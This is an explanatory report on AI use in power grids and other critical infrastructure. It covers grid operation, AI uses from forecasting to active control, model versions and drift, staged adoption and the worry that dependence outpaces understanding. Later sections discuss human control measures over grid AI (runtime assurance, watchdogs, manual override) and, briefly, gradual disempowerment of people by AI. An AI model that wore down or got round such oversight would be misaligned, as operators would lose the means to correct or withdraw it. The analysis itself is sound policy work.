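# AI in power grids and other critical infrastructure: gradual adoption and the review of new model versions

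## How a power grid is run, where AI is used in it, and what counts as a new model version

A power grid is the network of generators, lines, transformers and substations that produces electricity and delivers it to users. Grid operators have long used software to forecast demand and look for weak points in the grid. They are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to that software, first with models that learn from past data to predict demand and more recently with language models that search documents, explain alarms or draft recommendations. Most of this AI gives information to people, who then decide what to do, but some, mainly outside the large control rooms, already adjusts equipment by itself.

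Adding AI step by step raises two problems. A service may come to rely on AI before anyone knows how the AI behaves in conditions that occur once in ten years. The AI also keeps changing, so the version that engineers reviewed in spring may not be the one running in autumn. Both problems depend on what a grid has to do from second to second and how much of that work AI does today.

### Keeping supply and demand in balance

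Grids store little electricity compared with what they deliver, so at every moment generators have to produce about as much as customers use. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), lists three aims for running a grid: reliability (supplying electricity at all hours), stability (keeping frequency and voltage at their scheduled values) and affordability (generating at the lowest cost).

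Frequency shows whether the balance holds. Rotating machines still produce most of the electricity on the US grid, and their designers built them to hold 60 hertz, as AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* notes. When customers draw more power than the generators are producing, the difference comes out of the machines' own rotation. They slow down, and the frequency falls across the whole connected network. The standard formula for how fast it falls at first is

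df/dt = (f₀ × ΔP) / (2 × H × S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the imbalance (negative for a shortfall), S is the total rating of the running machines, and H is the number of seconds for which those machines could deliver their full rating from stored rotation alone. Take 60 hertz, machines rated at 100,000 megawatts and an H of 4 seconds. The sudden loss of a 1,000-megawatt power station then lowers the frequency by 0.075 hertz per second. If relays start to disconnect customers at 59.5 hertz, a common setting, they would do so in just under seven seconds unless something responded.

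No dispatcher can act in that time, so the first response is automatic. Governors on the generators admit more steam, gas or water within seconds, and batteries react even faster. A signal from the control room then adjusts the output of selected plants every few seconds until the frequency is back at 60 hertz, and a dispatch program reassigns output among plants every few minutes. People mostly plan further ahead. They decide which plants to start tonight for tomorrow, which lines a maintenance crew may take out, and how much spare capacity to hold. Forecasts matter because a plant that needs eight hours to start can't help that evening if an error is noticed at five in the afternoon.

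### Planning for the loss of any single component

Besides balancing the whole system, the operator must keep the flow on each line within what that line can safely carry. Suppose two identical lines run side by side and each can safely carry 1,000 megawatts. An operator will not send 2,000 megawatts down the pair, because if lightning took out one line, the whole flow would move to the other almost at once. That line would heat up, sag and perhaps touch a tree. Its protection would then switch it off, and the flow would move to other lines in the network. Large blackouts often spread this way. So the operator limits the pair to about 1,000 megawatts, leaving half the capacity unused.

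Under the N-1 rule, the network must survive the sudden loss of any one large component without anyone having to act. After such a loss, operators adjust generation and power flows, usually within about half an hour, until the network could survive another.

The rule has a limit that matters for any use of AI in a control room. PJM Interconnection operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. During a derecho, a long-lived windstorm, in 2022, it faced 16 transmission outages, 10 contingencies (possible further failures it had to guard against) and several overloaded parts of the network at once. It told the utility American Electric Power to disconnect some customers before anything else failed. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024), all PJM staff, acknowledge in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* that the company's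 tools and procedures suit the typical problem of one contingency and one constraint. The dispatchers that day faced conditions their software was not built for, and no AI was involved.

### The control room, its software and the relays

Transmission control rooms run the bulk power system, the large generators and high-voltage lines that supply local distribution networks. Choi and colleagues report about 140 of these control rooms in the United States, including backups. The control rooms process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds. Staff in the PJM control room include reliability engineers, meteorologists, generation dispatchers, master dispatchers and shift supervisors.

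Their main tool is the energy management system, the control-room software that collects grid measurements, estimates the state of the network and supports dispatch. Estimation is necessary because meters are noisy, some are broken, and many places have none. The usual method looks for the set of voltages x that makes

Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

as small as possible. Here zᵢ is what meter i reads, hᵢ(x) is what it ought to read if the voltages really were x, and σᵢ is its typical error, so that poor meters count for less. With that estimate in hand, the software removes each important line and generator in simulation, one at a time, and lists the losses that would overload something. Operators work from that list. A wrong estimate therefore passes silently into every later step, and so would a wrong forecast.

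Protective relays in substations measure current and voltage locally. When they detect a fault, they open a circuit breaker within about a tenth of a second, without instructions from the control room. They protect the equipment and isolate the fault, even if customers lose power as a result. An AI that advises a dispatcher cannot stop a relay from opening a breaker. Its bad advice would do damage earlier, by leaving the network in a condition where the next ordinary fault spreads.

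Other infrastructure shares some of this. Water utilities keep hours of supply in tanks, and gas pipelines hold a reserve of pressurised gas in the pipe, so staff have time to notice a bad instruction, though a wrong chemical dose at a waterworks can injure people directly. Railways have a safe state because engineers design signalling so that a failure stops the trains. A grid has no equivalent, because shutting it down is itself harmful. Telecoms networks are most like the grid in their speed and in how faults can spread, but they can delay or reroute traffic, and their operators change software far more often. All four need electricity and depend on operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment.

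### From forecasts to control

Uses of AI can be sorted by how much authority the AI has, from least to most: forecasting, anomaly detection, decision support, co-pilots and active control.

**Forecasting** gives AI the least authority, since a forecast changes nothing until a person or another program uses it. It is also the area where AI is most clearly in daily use. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's load, describes two working tools in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries hold, in total and individually. The other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can cut their use at short notice. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, with an update every hour. Seven fairly small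 models each make a prediction, and the tool averages them. Another model, a neural network designed for sequences, adds a forecast for some extreme weather. ERCOT lists the standard examples of wind, solar and general load forecasting among the industry's possible uses of machine learning, but not among its own current tools.

PJM's experience is more mixed. Walter and colleagues describe a model for forecasting net interchange, the power that flows between one operator's area and its neighbours. The model performed exceptionally well on certain interfaces, and PJM planned to put it into production, but dropped it because its builders were volunteers with other jobs and nobody was free to maintain it. AI forecasting is spreading elsewhere. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) lists demand forecasting and the ranking of maintenance jobs among utilities'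 uses of AI, and Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists a partnership between Google and the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper on AI-driven forecasting.

**Anomaly detection** flags readings that don't fit the usual pattern. RAND, an American research organisation, reports in *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* that operators in the US and abroad already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. ERCOT is applying anomaly detection to market prices. Most odd prices there come from bad input data to the dispatch program. The current rule-based checks are slow, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. ERCOT lists the machine-learning replacement as a current use but describes it as still in development.

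An alarm has little value unless whoever receives it has a procedure for responding. PJM tried two detectors and got little from either. One monitored bids in a financial market for transmission rights. The other monitored load at individual points on the network, and PJM staff could see anomalies appear on the map as a storm crossed an area. Neither helped anyone decide what to do, which is why PJM discontinued the load detector.

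**Decision support** means that the system informs or recommends and a person acts. After the 2022 storm, PJM researchers developed a method that calculates how much load to disconnect to relieve several constraints at once, and uses machine learning to propose which distribution feeders to switch off. The method passed its tests, but PJM staff concluded in internal discussion that an operator would still have to verify each plan before it went to a utility. PJM also tested several algorithms for identifying outage tickets that involve switching on new equipment. The best one needed too much preparation of the text, so PJM left the work to people.

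A second wave of such tools uses language models, and most are in laboratories. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) has put an early-stage demonstration called aLLarMa online. It covers a single substation and answers typed questions about alarms with a diagram, a table and a written explanation. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services plan to test operator-support AI in the laboratory's control centre, using simulated scenarios. Two years earlier, ISON's *Knowledge sharing brief AI in power systems* (2024), a note from a technical session among system operators, had placed automated decision support at the stage of scoping research.

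A **co-pilot** is decision support that carries out several steps on request, such as looking up records, running a study and drafting a recommendation. The best-known case is at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO). Owners of lines and power stations send CAISO many maintenance requests, and staff check each one because mistakes carry over into market and reliability studies. In 2025 CAISO began a trial of Genie, an assistant from the software company OATI. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, for CAISO) explains that Genie first retrieves past requests, operating procedures and public price data, then passes them to a language model that writes an answer with references. Genie is meant to flag anomalies in a new request, identify which transmission paths the work affects and suggest next steps, while operators make the final decision.

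Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reported that in July 2025 operators were testing each of Genie's four agents (components with separate tasks) individually, with integration planned for December. At the end of that year, CAISO's chief executive, Mainzer (2025), still called Genie a pilot in *California ISO 2025 year in review*. OATI, the vendor, has since presented Genie alongside other projects at a 2026 panel, and OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* refers to real deployment experience and to what is running in control rooms today. CAISO's own statements support only a pilot with advisory output.

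The other named co-pilots are research systems. *GridMind*, from Argonne National Laboratory, describes a language model that coordinates a group of agents. One agent schedules generation, and another uses hurricane forecasts to look for equipment that could fail. Established engineering tools supply all the numbers, so the language model never calculates a power flow itself. Argonne tested GridMind on standard grid models and reports consistently correct results, but describes no use in a working control room. NREL's eGridGPT is also a laboratory platform. It combines a language model with other agents and a digital twin, which is a running simulation of the grid. PJM has tried a simpler tool, a chatbot that searches its public manuals and tariff. After several months of testing, PJM judged it imperfect but potentially a real help to staff.

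In **active control**, the system itself changes equipment settings, with or without a person's final approval. The clearest examples are at the edges of the grid. RAND describes AI that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings, AI that shifts electricity use to cheaper hours (for example, by delaying a washing machine until the evening), and automatic control of wind-farm turbines. ERCOT lists learned control of batteries, voltage and frequency among possible uses, but its list of current uses includes no controllers. Control at the edges can still have a large effect, because a thousand buildings responding to the same signal in the same minute look to control-room operators like a power station switching on or off.

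### What the surveys measure

In a widely circulated survey result from October 2025, 96% of more than 160 energy executives called AI a strategic focus, while 42% were still at an exploratory or early stage. The 96% figure comes from the *Utility Innovation Report* (2025) by National Grid Partners, the venture-capital arm of National Grid, a utility in Great Britain and the north-eastern United States. National Grid Partners announced an investment in AI ventures in the same release. According to DJS Research's *Almost two thirds of utility leaders have increased their innovation budget*, the sample was 166 people involved in innovation at utilities around the world, who answered in June and July 2025. People whose job is innovation will tend to call a new technology strategic. Two-thirds of the respondents also named a shortage of talent as the main obstacle, which fits PJM's account of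 projects that failed for lack of staff.

The second half is less well supported. The "early stage" wording appears in AllMind's *Empowering the Grid*, an automated summary of another article, which also describes the sample differently, as a mix of utility, oil and gas, and renewables executives. Utility Dive's *Utilities see AI as tool for grid modernization but lack expertise* is the better source because it reports on the survey itself, and it gives 42% as the share that planned targeted AI deployments over the next two years. A utility that plans a deployment may already have several running, so the 42% isn't a good measure of how immature the sector is.

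Other surveys have quite different results. Itron (2025), which sells metering and grid technology, surveyed 500 electric-utility executives in the US and Canada and found that 81% of North American utilities already use AI. S&P Global found that 27% of energy and utility respondents had agentic AI (systems that carry out several steps by themselves) "already integrated across their organization", and another 33% had it in particular departments or projects. A newer survey, BRG's *AI in Energy Report 2026* (2026), asked 100 executives already involved in their companies' AI work, half from fossil-fuel companies and half from clean energy, and found that adoption is growing.

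The figure of 27% of companies with agentic AI throughout the organisation is hard to reconcile with the evidence from named control rooms, where a single advisory assistant at CAISO counts as pioneering. The most likely explanation is that executives answer for the whole company, including billing, customer service and office software. A regulator cannot tell from these figures how many dispatchers act on AI advice during a shift. Records might not show this either. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

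### Three kinds of model

"AI" in these examples covers systems that engineers would review in very different ways.

ERCOT trains its battery forecaster, a small model, in-house. It holds the model, the training data and years of records to test against. Its staff can run a new version on last winter's data and compare its errors with the old version's on the same day. The model outputs a number, which they can check against what happened a few hours later.

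A learned controller is harder to test. It is usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulated grid, receives rewards or penalties, and settles on a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action. Past records are of limited use for testing it. If the controller would have charged a battery that the operators left idle, the records can't show how the rest of that day would have gone. Engineers have to test it in a simulator, where every action alters the next situation, so the results depend on how accurately the simulator represents the grid.

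When a vendor hosts a language model, the operator usually has neither the weights (the numbers that training produces) nor the training data. The model's behaviour also depends on its written instructions, the documents it retrieves and the tools it can call. The same question may produce differently worded answers. ERCOT lists several reasons why language models are unreliable for critical uses, including their probabilistic output, the limited amount of text they can take in at once, and their lack of adaptation to physical principles. According to OATI's *Under the Hood of CAISO's AI Outage Management Pilot*, Genie runs in OATI's private data centres, and OATI tailored the underlying models with CAISO's outage history and procedures. S&P Global found that 46% of its energy and utility respondents had acquired AI as an upgrade or add-on to an existing application.

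Researchers are working on models that fall between these kinds. POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports a Brookhaven National Laboratory scientist's claim that "grid foundation models" can finish studies for connecting data centres in minutes. These are large models that train on voltages, power and frequency instead of text. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for the same kind of study. Engineers have weeks to find a mistake in this planning work, while a dispatcher may have only minutes to find one.

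### What makes a new version, and what is only drift

A model version is a fixed combination of model weights, instructions, connected tools and settings. Changing any of them creates a new version, even if the product name stays the same.

| Event | What changes | Who can cause it | How it could look on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Weights, from newer data | The operator's own staff | Staff refit a battery forecaster after many new batteries connect |
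| Fine-tuning | Weights, through extra training on narrow material | Vendor or operator | A vendor trains a language model further on one operator's outage records |
| Replacement by the vendor | All the weights at once | Vendor, sometimes with little notice | The assistant keeps its name and screen but runs on a newer language model |
| Changed instruction | The standing text that directs a language model | Whoever maintains that text | The assistant now leaves out requests below a certain voltage |
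| New tool or permission | What the system can read or do | Vendor or the operator's IT staff | An assistant that could read maintenance requests can now approve them |
| Changed setting | A threshold, or the number of documents to retrieve | Almost anyone with access | A higher alarm threshold cuts nuisance alerts, and perhaps a few real ones |

Giving a model a new permission can matter more than changing its weights. An assistant moves from decision support to active control when someone first lets it submit a switching instruction, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Connecting components also creates a new version. CAISO's operators tested Genie's four agents one at a time, which is a sensible way to find faults early, but those tests don't cover the four agents passing work to one another. By the same definition, GridMind is several versions, because Argonne ran it with different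 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Argonne found that the results held up across these models, which is encouraging, but the finding applies only to the test cases it ran.

Some changes are hard to classify. Genie's answers depend on a library of procedures and past requests that grows every day. A request added to the library is ordinary input, like a new temperature reading for a forecaster. A rewritten operating procedure is closer to a changed instruction, because the assistant bases its recommendations on it. It seems safer to treat a rewritten procedure as a new version, even if the IT department would not log it as one.

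Drift is the opposite case, in which the model stays the same but the conditions it was trained on change. Between March and May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, weekday peak load in PJM's area fell by 10.4% on average. If a model trained only on earlier years had forecast a peak of 90,000 megawatts, it would have been about 9,400 megawatts too high, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors, even though the software had no fault and there was no change for anyone to review. That shift was sudden, but Walter and colleagues point out that degradation can also be gradual, which makes it hard to tell when to retrain the model or switch to a backup. They also note that alarms and dashboards help only if staff are free to respond to them. The failure of PJM's monitor for market bids was more visible, because its charts became wrong or stopped working when the market data changed.

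Drift and new versions are different things, but each tends to lead to the other. Operators usually correct drift by retraining the model, which creates a new version. ERCOT expects to tune its models continuously because the Texas grid is changing, at times very fast. If an operator freezes a model to keep its review valid, the model will fit the grid less well each year, but if the operator keeps it current, the version in use will usually be newer than the one reviewers tested.

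## The case for adopting AI step by step

Operators take a risk whether they freeze a model, update it, or use no AI at all. Many engineers at grid operators and US national laboratories begin their case for adoption with the last of these risks. *AI for the Grid*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, presents that case to policymakers. The argument is that grids are becoming harder to run by older methods and that delay does harm. Engineers can learn a new tool's faults safely if they give it little authority at first and keep the means to take that authority back.

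### Why older methods are under strain

Planners used to predict demand from the weather and the time of day, then instruct power stations to match it. CSIS quotes a 2024 warning from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) that operators have fewer power sources they can turn up on instruction, and that supply is more exposed to shortages of fuel, reservoir water and battery charge. NERC writes reliability standards for the bulk power system. Demand is changing too. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey et al., 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory (INL), points out that a data centre's load depends on its computing work, which can't be predicted from the weather or the time of day. CSIS expects US data-centre demand to grow from 4 to 84 gigawatts by 2030.

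Older methods also waste capacity. A power line can carry more on a cool, windy night than on a hot, still afternoon, because moving air cools it. Operators have traditionally given each line a fixed, cautious rating. When a line reaches that rating, it can't carry any more cheap power, so a more expensive station on the other side runs instead. CSIS estimates that this congestion costs over $20 billion a year in the United States. A model that estimates the wind along each stretch of line would let operators raise the rating when the weather allows and lower it when it doesn't. Cautious ratings cause only part of the congestion, so better ones would save only part of the $20 billion.

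New power projects take a median of about five years from requesting a grid connection to operating. AI could shorten the connection studies, though permits and construction would still take time. Utility Dive reports official figures showing that US customers lost power for an average of 11 hours in 2024, nearly double the average of the previous decade. Hurricanes accounted for 80% of those hours, which leaves about 2.2 hours for everything else. Software can help a utility place repair crews before a hurricane but can't keep the lines up, so the outage figures are weaker evidence for AI than they look.

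Adoption has still been slow. CSIS cites International Energy Agency surveys in which 70% of grid operators used AI for asset management and planning, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as load forecasting. Operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred software that advises them. The staged approach is meant to address that scepticism with evidence.

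### Five stages from old records to automatic action

Stewart and colleagues recommend that a utility run a new tool alongside its staff, then let it advise them, and only then let it act. They also recommend extensive validation against simulations and field data. Placing the simulation and field-data tests first gives five stages for first adoption, and later model versions may go through a shorter sequence. One tool that could go through these stages is an AI that controls a voltage regulator, a transformer that can raise or lower its output in small steps as load changes along a line.

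Engineers begin with an offline test on historical data. They use the model to predict voltages on days it did not train on, and compare its errors with those of the present method. Much of what they learn is about the data. For example, a zero in the records may mean that a sensor was offline. Stewart and colleagues estimate that data preparation takes up to 80% of development time. The records may also hold too few of the events that matter. A utility with only a dozen recorded transformer failures may be unable to train a failure predictor from its data alone. Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Cognito Framework Workbook*, INL's later guide for utilities, treat a missing baseline as a warning sign, because nobody can tell whether the AI is an improvement without one. The model should go forward only if it beats the present method by a margin that engineers set in advance, on the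 worst days as well as the ordinary ones. Engineers can still drop the model without affecting the grid, because the two are not connected at this stage.

Because old records are a poor test of a controller, the tool next controls a simulated grid. Engineers can trip lines, corrupt sensor readings and see whether the AI works against neighbouring regulators. Stewart and colleagues say the simulator's errors can add up to about 10%, so if the simulated flow on a 1,000-megawatt line reaches 950 megawatts, the true flow could be 1,045. Engineers should therefore set tighter limits in the simulation than on the real line. They should move the tool to the next stage only if it stays within those limits in every scenario, and redesign it if it doesn't. Even a tool that passes won't have been tested in situations the simulator's builders never thought of.

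In shadow running, the tool receives live data and staff record its outputs without using them. Stewart and colleagues suggest doing this for some months. It exposes faults that don't show up in tidy records. For instance, an AI may need to adjust a battery within one second, while its data take five seconds to arrive. Staff can also review each disagreement between the tool and the operator and work out which was right. They can let the tool advise once its data arrive reliably and they can explain the disagreements. If either condition isn't met, they disconnect it, and the control room carries on as before. Shadow running doesn't show how the grid would have responded to the tool's choices, because nobody carried them out.

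At the advice stage, an operator sees each recommendation and decides whether to act on it. CAISO's outage assistant, Genie, is one such pilot. A good recommendation includes a short reason, for example that high load has pushed the voltage at a named point past its limit. Stewart and colleagues relay NERC's warning that people often assume an AI reasons as they do. The trial therefore has to test the operators too, including whether they catch bad advice. If the trial goes badly, they ignore the tool and use the methods they already know.

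Stewart and colleagues give 99% correct recommendations as an example of what could justify the move to automatic action. At that rate, a tool that makes 200 adjustments a day would still make two mistakes a day, so the threshold has to depend on the consequences of a mistake. If engineers count a recommendation as correct whenever an operator accepts it, they measure only agreement. A tired operator may accept almost anything, so someone other than the operator needs to check a sample.

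In the last stage the AI operates the regulator directly, at first on one line and within a fixed range of settings. A simple program checks each action and blocks any that would break the network's limits, a method engineers call runtime assurance. A separate "watchdog" tracks the quality of the incoming data and the processing time. When an output is out of bounds or the model's confidence is low, control returns to a person or to a conservative fixed rule. Stewart and colleagues want every system to have a manual override and a fallback, meaning the people, procedures and simpler equipment that take over when the AI fails or someone switches it off. This is the first stage at which engineers see how the grid and the tool affect each other hour after hour. They can widen the tool's range as its record grows, or narrow it again.

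Stewart and colleagues would also let utilities relax some of the independent checks as trust increases, though they see value in keeping them as a safety net. This is the least convincing part of their advice, because a simple check takes few resources to keep, and a year without incidents provides almost no evidence about the rare event the check guards against.

### INL's ranking of uses by consequence and readiness

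Some uses can safely move through these stages faster than others. Stewart and colleagues think an AI that writes outage messages to customers can run by itself, while one that controls a transmission breaker should stay under human supervision. Jones and colleagues turned this idea into a catalogue that rates each use on two scales. The consequence scale (Low, Moderate, High, Highest) rates how serious the effects would be if the AI failed, gave wrong outputs or performed poorly. The readiness scale has three levels: Ready Now for products in wide use, Emerging for pilots and early deployments, and Future State for research that is typically at least three to five years from widespread adoption.

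Predictive maintenance, which estimates when equipment will fail, is rated Low risk and Ready Now. A wrong estimate usually leads to an unnecessary repair or a late one. Engineers review the schedule over weeks or months, and ordinary inspections continue. Autonomous grid control is rated Highest risk and Future State. It would change protection settings and reroute power by itself within milliseconds or seconds, so a mistake could spread through the network before anyone could review it. The risk and readiness ratings are independent. Wildfire monitoring, for example, is Ready Now but High risk, because a missed fire can kill people and a false alarm can lead a utility to cut power to a whole district.

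After choosing a use for AI, the utility scores it from 0 to 5 in nine categories, including lost service, safety, equipment damage, cost and reputation. It then adds up the scores. A total of 0 to 15 is low risk, 16 to 30 is medium, and 31 to 45 is high. Medium and high totals require a deeper analysis of how the system could fail.

Adding the scores can hide a serious risk in one category. A mobile tool that wrongly tells a repair crew that a line is dead could kill a worker without causing an outage. If it scores 5 for safety and 1 in each of the other eight categories, its total is 13, which is low risk. Even if its reputation score were 3 instead of 1, the total would be 15, still low. A utility could avoid this by treating a 5 for safety as high risk whatever the total. Any such ranking also calls for caution because, according to Stewart and colleagues, the same use can be moderate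 risk in one company and high risk in another, depending on how much the company relies on the AI.

### What one cold week in Europe suggests about the benefits

RAND has estimated what some of these tools would be worth. In the underlying study, van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues (2024), in *The use of AI for improving energy security*, used PyPSA, a Python program for modelling power systems. They modelled one bitterly cold week in Europe, where they had found the best data, and tried three applications:

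| Application | Energy reserves | Costs or prices |
|---|---|---|
| Load reduction: AI adjusts heating and cooling in large buildings | More than doubled | Average costs fell by around 10% |
| Load shifting: AI moves electricity use to cheaper hours | Improved, with fewer sharp swings in demand | Little effect on prices |
| Automatic control of wind-farm turbines | No benefit reported | Almost no savings |

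On a tight grid, a small cut in demand can double the reserve. If power stations can supply 100 gigawatts and customers want 95, the reserve is 5 gigawatts. If buildings then use 5 gigawatts less, the reserve doubles, although demand has fallen by only about 5%. Load shifting moves consumption to other hours without reducing it, and in a week when every hour is cold, there may be few cheap hours to move it to. That would explain why prices hardly changed.

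The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Spare capacity is worth most during a week of extreme cold, so the 10% saving can't be assumed to hold for a whole year. PyPSA also doesn't simulate an AI making decisions. The modeller has to represent each application as a change in demand or generation, so the result shows how much a controller would help if it worked as assumed. Van Soest and colleagues found no evidence that AI on the grid's side of the customer's meter helped, though they note that the limits of their method may explain this. Combining applications didn't necessarily improve energy security in every respect, and in a separate RAND simulation, grid performance slipped as more operators adopted AI. The van Soest study therefore supports using AI in buildings but gives little support for using it in the control room.

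Field evidence is more limited. Stewart and colleagues describe a system at Entergy Louisiana that uses smart-meter data to predict which local transformers are close to failing, so that crews can replace them before they do. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages and saved more than 48,000 outage minutes, or about 90 minutes per outage. These figures are hard to verify because prevented outages can't be observed. A comparison with similar districts that lacked the system would be more persuasive.

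### The risks of doing without AI

Stewart and colleagues argue that not using AI has consequences too, and they rate those as well. The table shows some of those ratings next to the catalogue's ratings for AI that fails.

| Use | If the AI fails (Jones and colleagues) | Readiness | If the utility has no AI (Stewart and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | Low | Ready Now | Low |
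| Locating faults | High | Emerging | High |
| Outage management | High | Emerging | Moderate |
| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Future State | Moderate |

These ratings give utilities good reason to wait on autonomous control. The case for waiting is much less clear when AI is used to locate faults. A wrong location sends crews to the wrong place, but without AI, crews may take longer to find a fallen live line that could start a fire.

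The argument against refusing AI is most persuasive when AI is compared with how control rooms work today. During the 2022 windstorm, PJM's dispatchers had to work with tools built for simpler conditions. People under that pressure are slow and misread complex situations. If dispatchers chose the wrong plan one time in ten and a tested tool did so one time in fifty, banning the tool would cause failures, although no incident report would list the ban as a cause. Refusing now may also lead to worse adoption later. A utility that has never run a pilot could find in five years that it needs AI, and would then have to buy a product in a hurry with no staff able to judge it.

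Nobody has measured those error rates, however, and Stewart and colleagues' ratings are qualitative judgements. Utilities also have alternatives to AI, such as better conventional software, more dispatchers or new lines. Sensors on power lines, for example, can also support weather-based ratings. The risk of refusing AI for a particular job is only as large as AI's advantage over the best of these alternatives.

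### What the staged approach assumes

Adopting AI step by step is safe only if each stage reveals the failures that would matter at the next. A condition that occurs once in ten years has about a one-in-twenty chance of occurring during a six-month trial. If storms account for 1% of a tool's decisions, the tool can get every storm decision wrong and still be right 99% of the time. Simulation can reveal some of the failures a trial misses, but only in storms that someone thought to simulate.

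Stepping back also has to stay possible. In the first three stages it clearly is, because nobody relies on the AI's work yet. Later it depends on people keeping up the old methods, and Stewart and colleagues warn that staff may lose the skills for tasks that AI takes over. Changes to the grid can also make stepping back harder. Suppose weather-based ratings let an operator run a 1,000-megawatt line at 1,150, and a 150-megawatt data centre connects because of the extra capacity. The operator can still switch the AI off, but if the line goes back to its old rating, the operator has to find another 150 megawatts or disconnect someone.

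## The case that gradual adoption creates dependence before understanding

An operator depends on an AI when it can no longer run its service to the required standard without the AI. Critics of gradual adoption can accept that each step is sensible and still worry that, after enough steps, the control room will have an off switch but using it would leave the operator short of power, staff or working software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which discusses critical infrastructure briefly among much larger dangers, likewise describes how an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system, yet find it hard to stop because it has no workable alternative.

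### The argument in five steps

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Each extension of AI brings a local benefit large enough to justify it.
2. Each extension also changes the organisation around the AI: how many people it employs, how much spare capacity it holds, which procedures it follows and which suppliers it needs.
3. These changes make withdrawing the AI more expensive every year.
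4. Operators learn how the AI behaves in rare conditions more slowly than they extend its use.
5. Evidence that they ought to withdraw the AI may therefore arrive when they no longer can.

Operators can come to depend on AI before they understand it, even if nobody is careless. An engineer who has a better forecast ought to use it, and once staff trust the forecast, it is reasonable to let software draft a plan from it. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a similar shift already under way in power-system research, from models that forecast and optimise to language-model agents.

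Knowledge about rare conditions grows slowly, partly because they seldom occur. If a condition has a one-in-ten chance of occurring in any year, an operator has only a 27% chance of seeing it in three years of use, while about a thousand ordinary days add to everyone's confidence. Tests can miss such conditions too. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, gives the example of a transformer that overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as cloud cuts the output of solar farms. According to *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), automated systems may fail to act, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically in truly new conditions.

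This conclusion is tentative because it depends on how quickly the AI becomes hard to withdraw and how quickly operators learn how it behaves in rare conditions. Operators can influence both. They can keep spare plant for longer, so that withdrawal stays easier, or run harsher simulations to learn faster. The argument doesn't show that AI performs badly in rare conditions, and it might do better than people. The concern is that if it does perform badly, operators will find out only after they have lost the ability to withdraw it.

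### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, set out this idea before modern AI, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once they know enough, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

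Genus and Stirling also describe the less familiar parts of Collingridge's work. He used "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. When nobody knew that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because a wrong choice would then lose less money. He also listed features that make a technology hard to correct, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power and the US space shuttle.

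By those criteria a forecasting model looks harmless, because it is cheap and staff could in principle remove it in an afternoon, whereas a power station has all the features on Collingridge's list. His dilemma therefore applies to grid AI mainly where a small, flexible change in software leads to a large, inflexible change in equipment or staffing, and anyone making the argument has to show that link.

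Collingridge's work also gives critics of gradual adoption only partial support, because he favoured small, reversible steps and wanted society to avoid decisions that it cannot take incrementally. His position is close to the case for adopting AI in stages, as long as operators can reverse each stage. He also used an energy example to warn against too much spare capacity. In what he called the hedging circle, planners assume generous growth in demand to be on the safe side and build power stations to match. Customers then adjust to the plentiful supply, and the forecast comes true. Someone who accepts this argument could welcome a better forecast that lets an old plant close. Genus and Stirling write about accountability in innovation generally and make no claim about AI or control rooms.

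### RAND's warning and gradual disempowerment

In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND paper from January 2025, Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues apply the idea to the electricity sector. They warn that "early successes might mask issues or instability from full proliferation and utilization". Because adoption is gradual, they write, even its direct consequences may not be evident at once, and risks may compound as separate applications start to interact. They cite Genus and Stirling for the concern that adoption could outpace efforts to guide it.

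Of the three sources, the paper by Tapia and colleagues comes closest to the argument about grids, but it supports only part of it. They warn that a tool that works well for a few users may work badly when most have it, but they don't claim that operators will become unable to withdraw it. The warning is their reason for running a simulation, not a finding from it. The simulation has not been peer reviewed and cannot represent a cascading blackout.

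*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account of how local decisions add up. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people's labour and thought. If AI replaces that contribution, the pressure to serve people weakens, and humanity could permanently lose influence over its own institutions. This could happen without a sudden leap in AI capability or a plan by the AI systems, if individuals and institutions just follow their local incentives.

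Some of this carries over to a control room. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms stop developing human skills because they expect AI to take over the work, even if it can't do it yet. A utility would be doing this if it cancelled its training scheme for forecasters in 2027 because of a product it expected in 2029. They also note that any limit on AI gives up some value, which gives people a reason to get round it.

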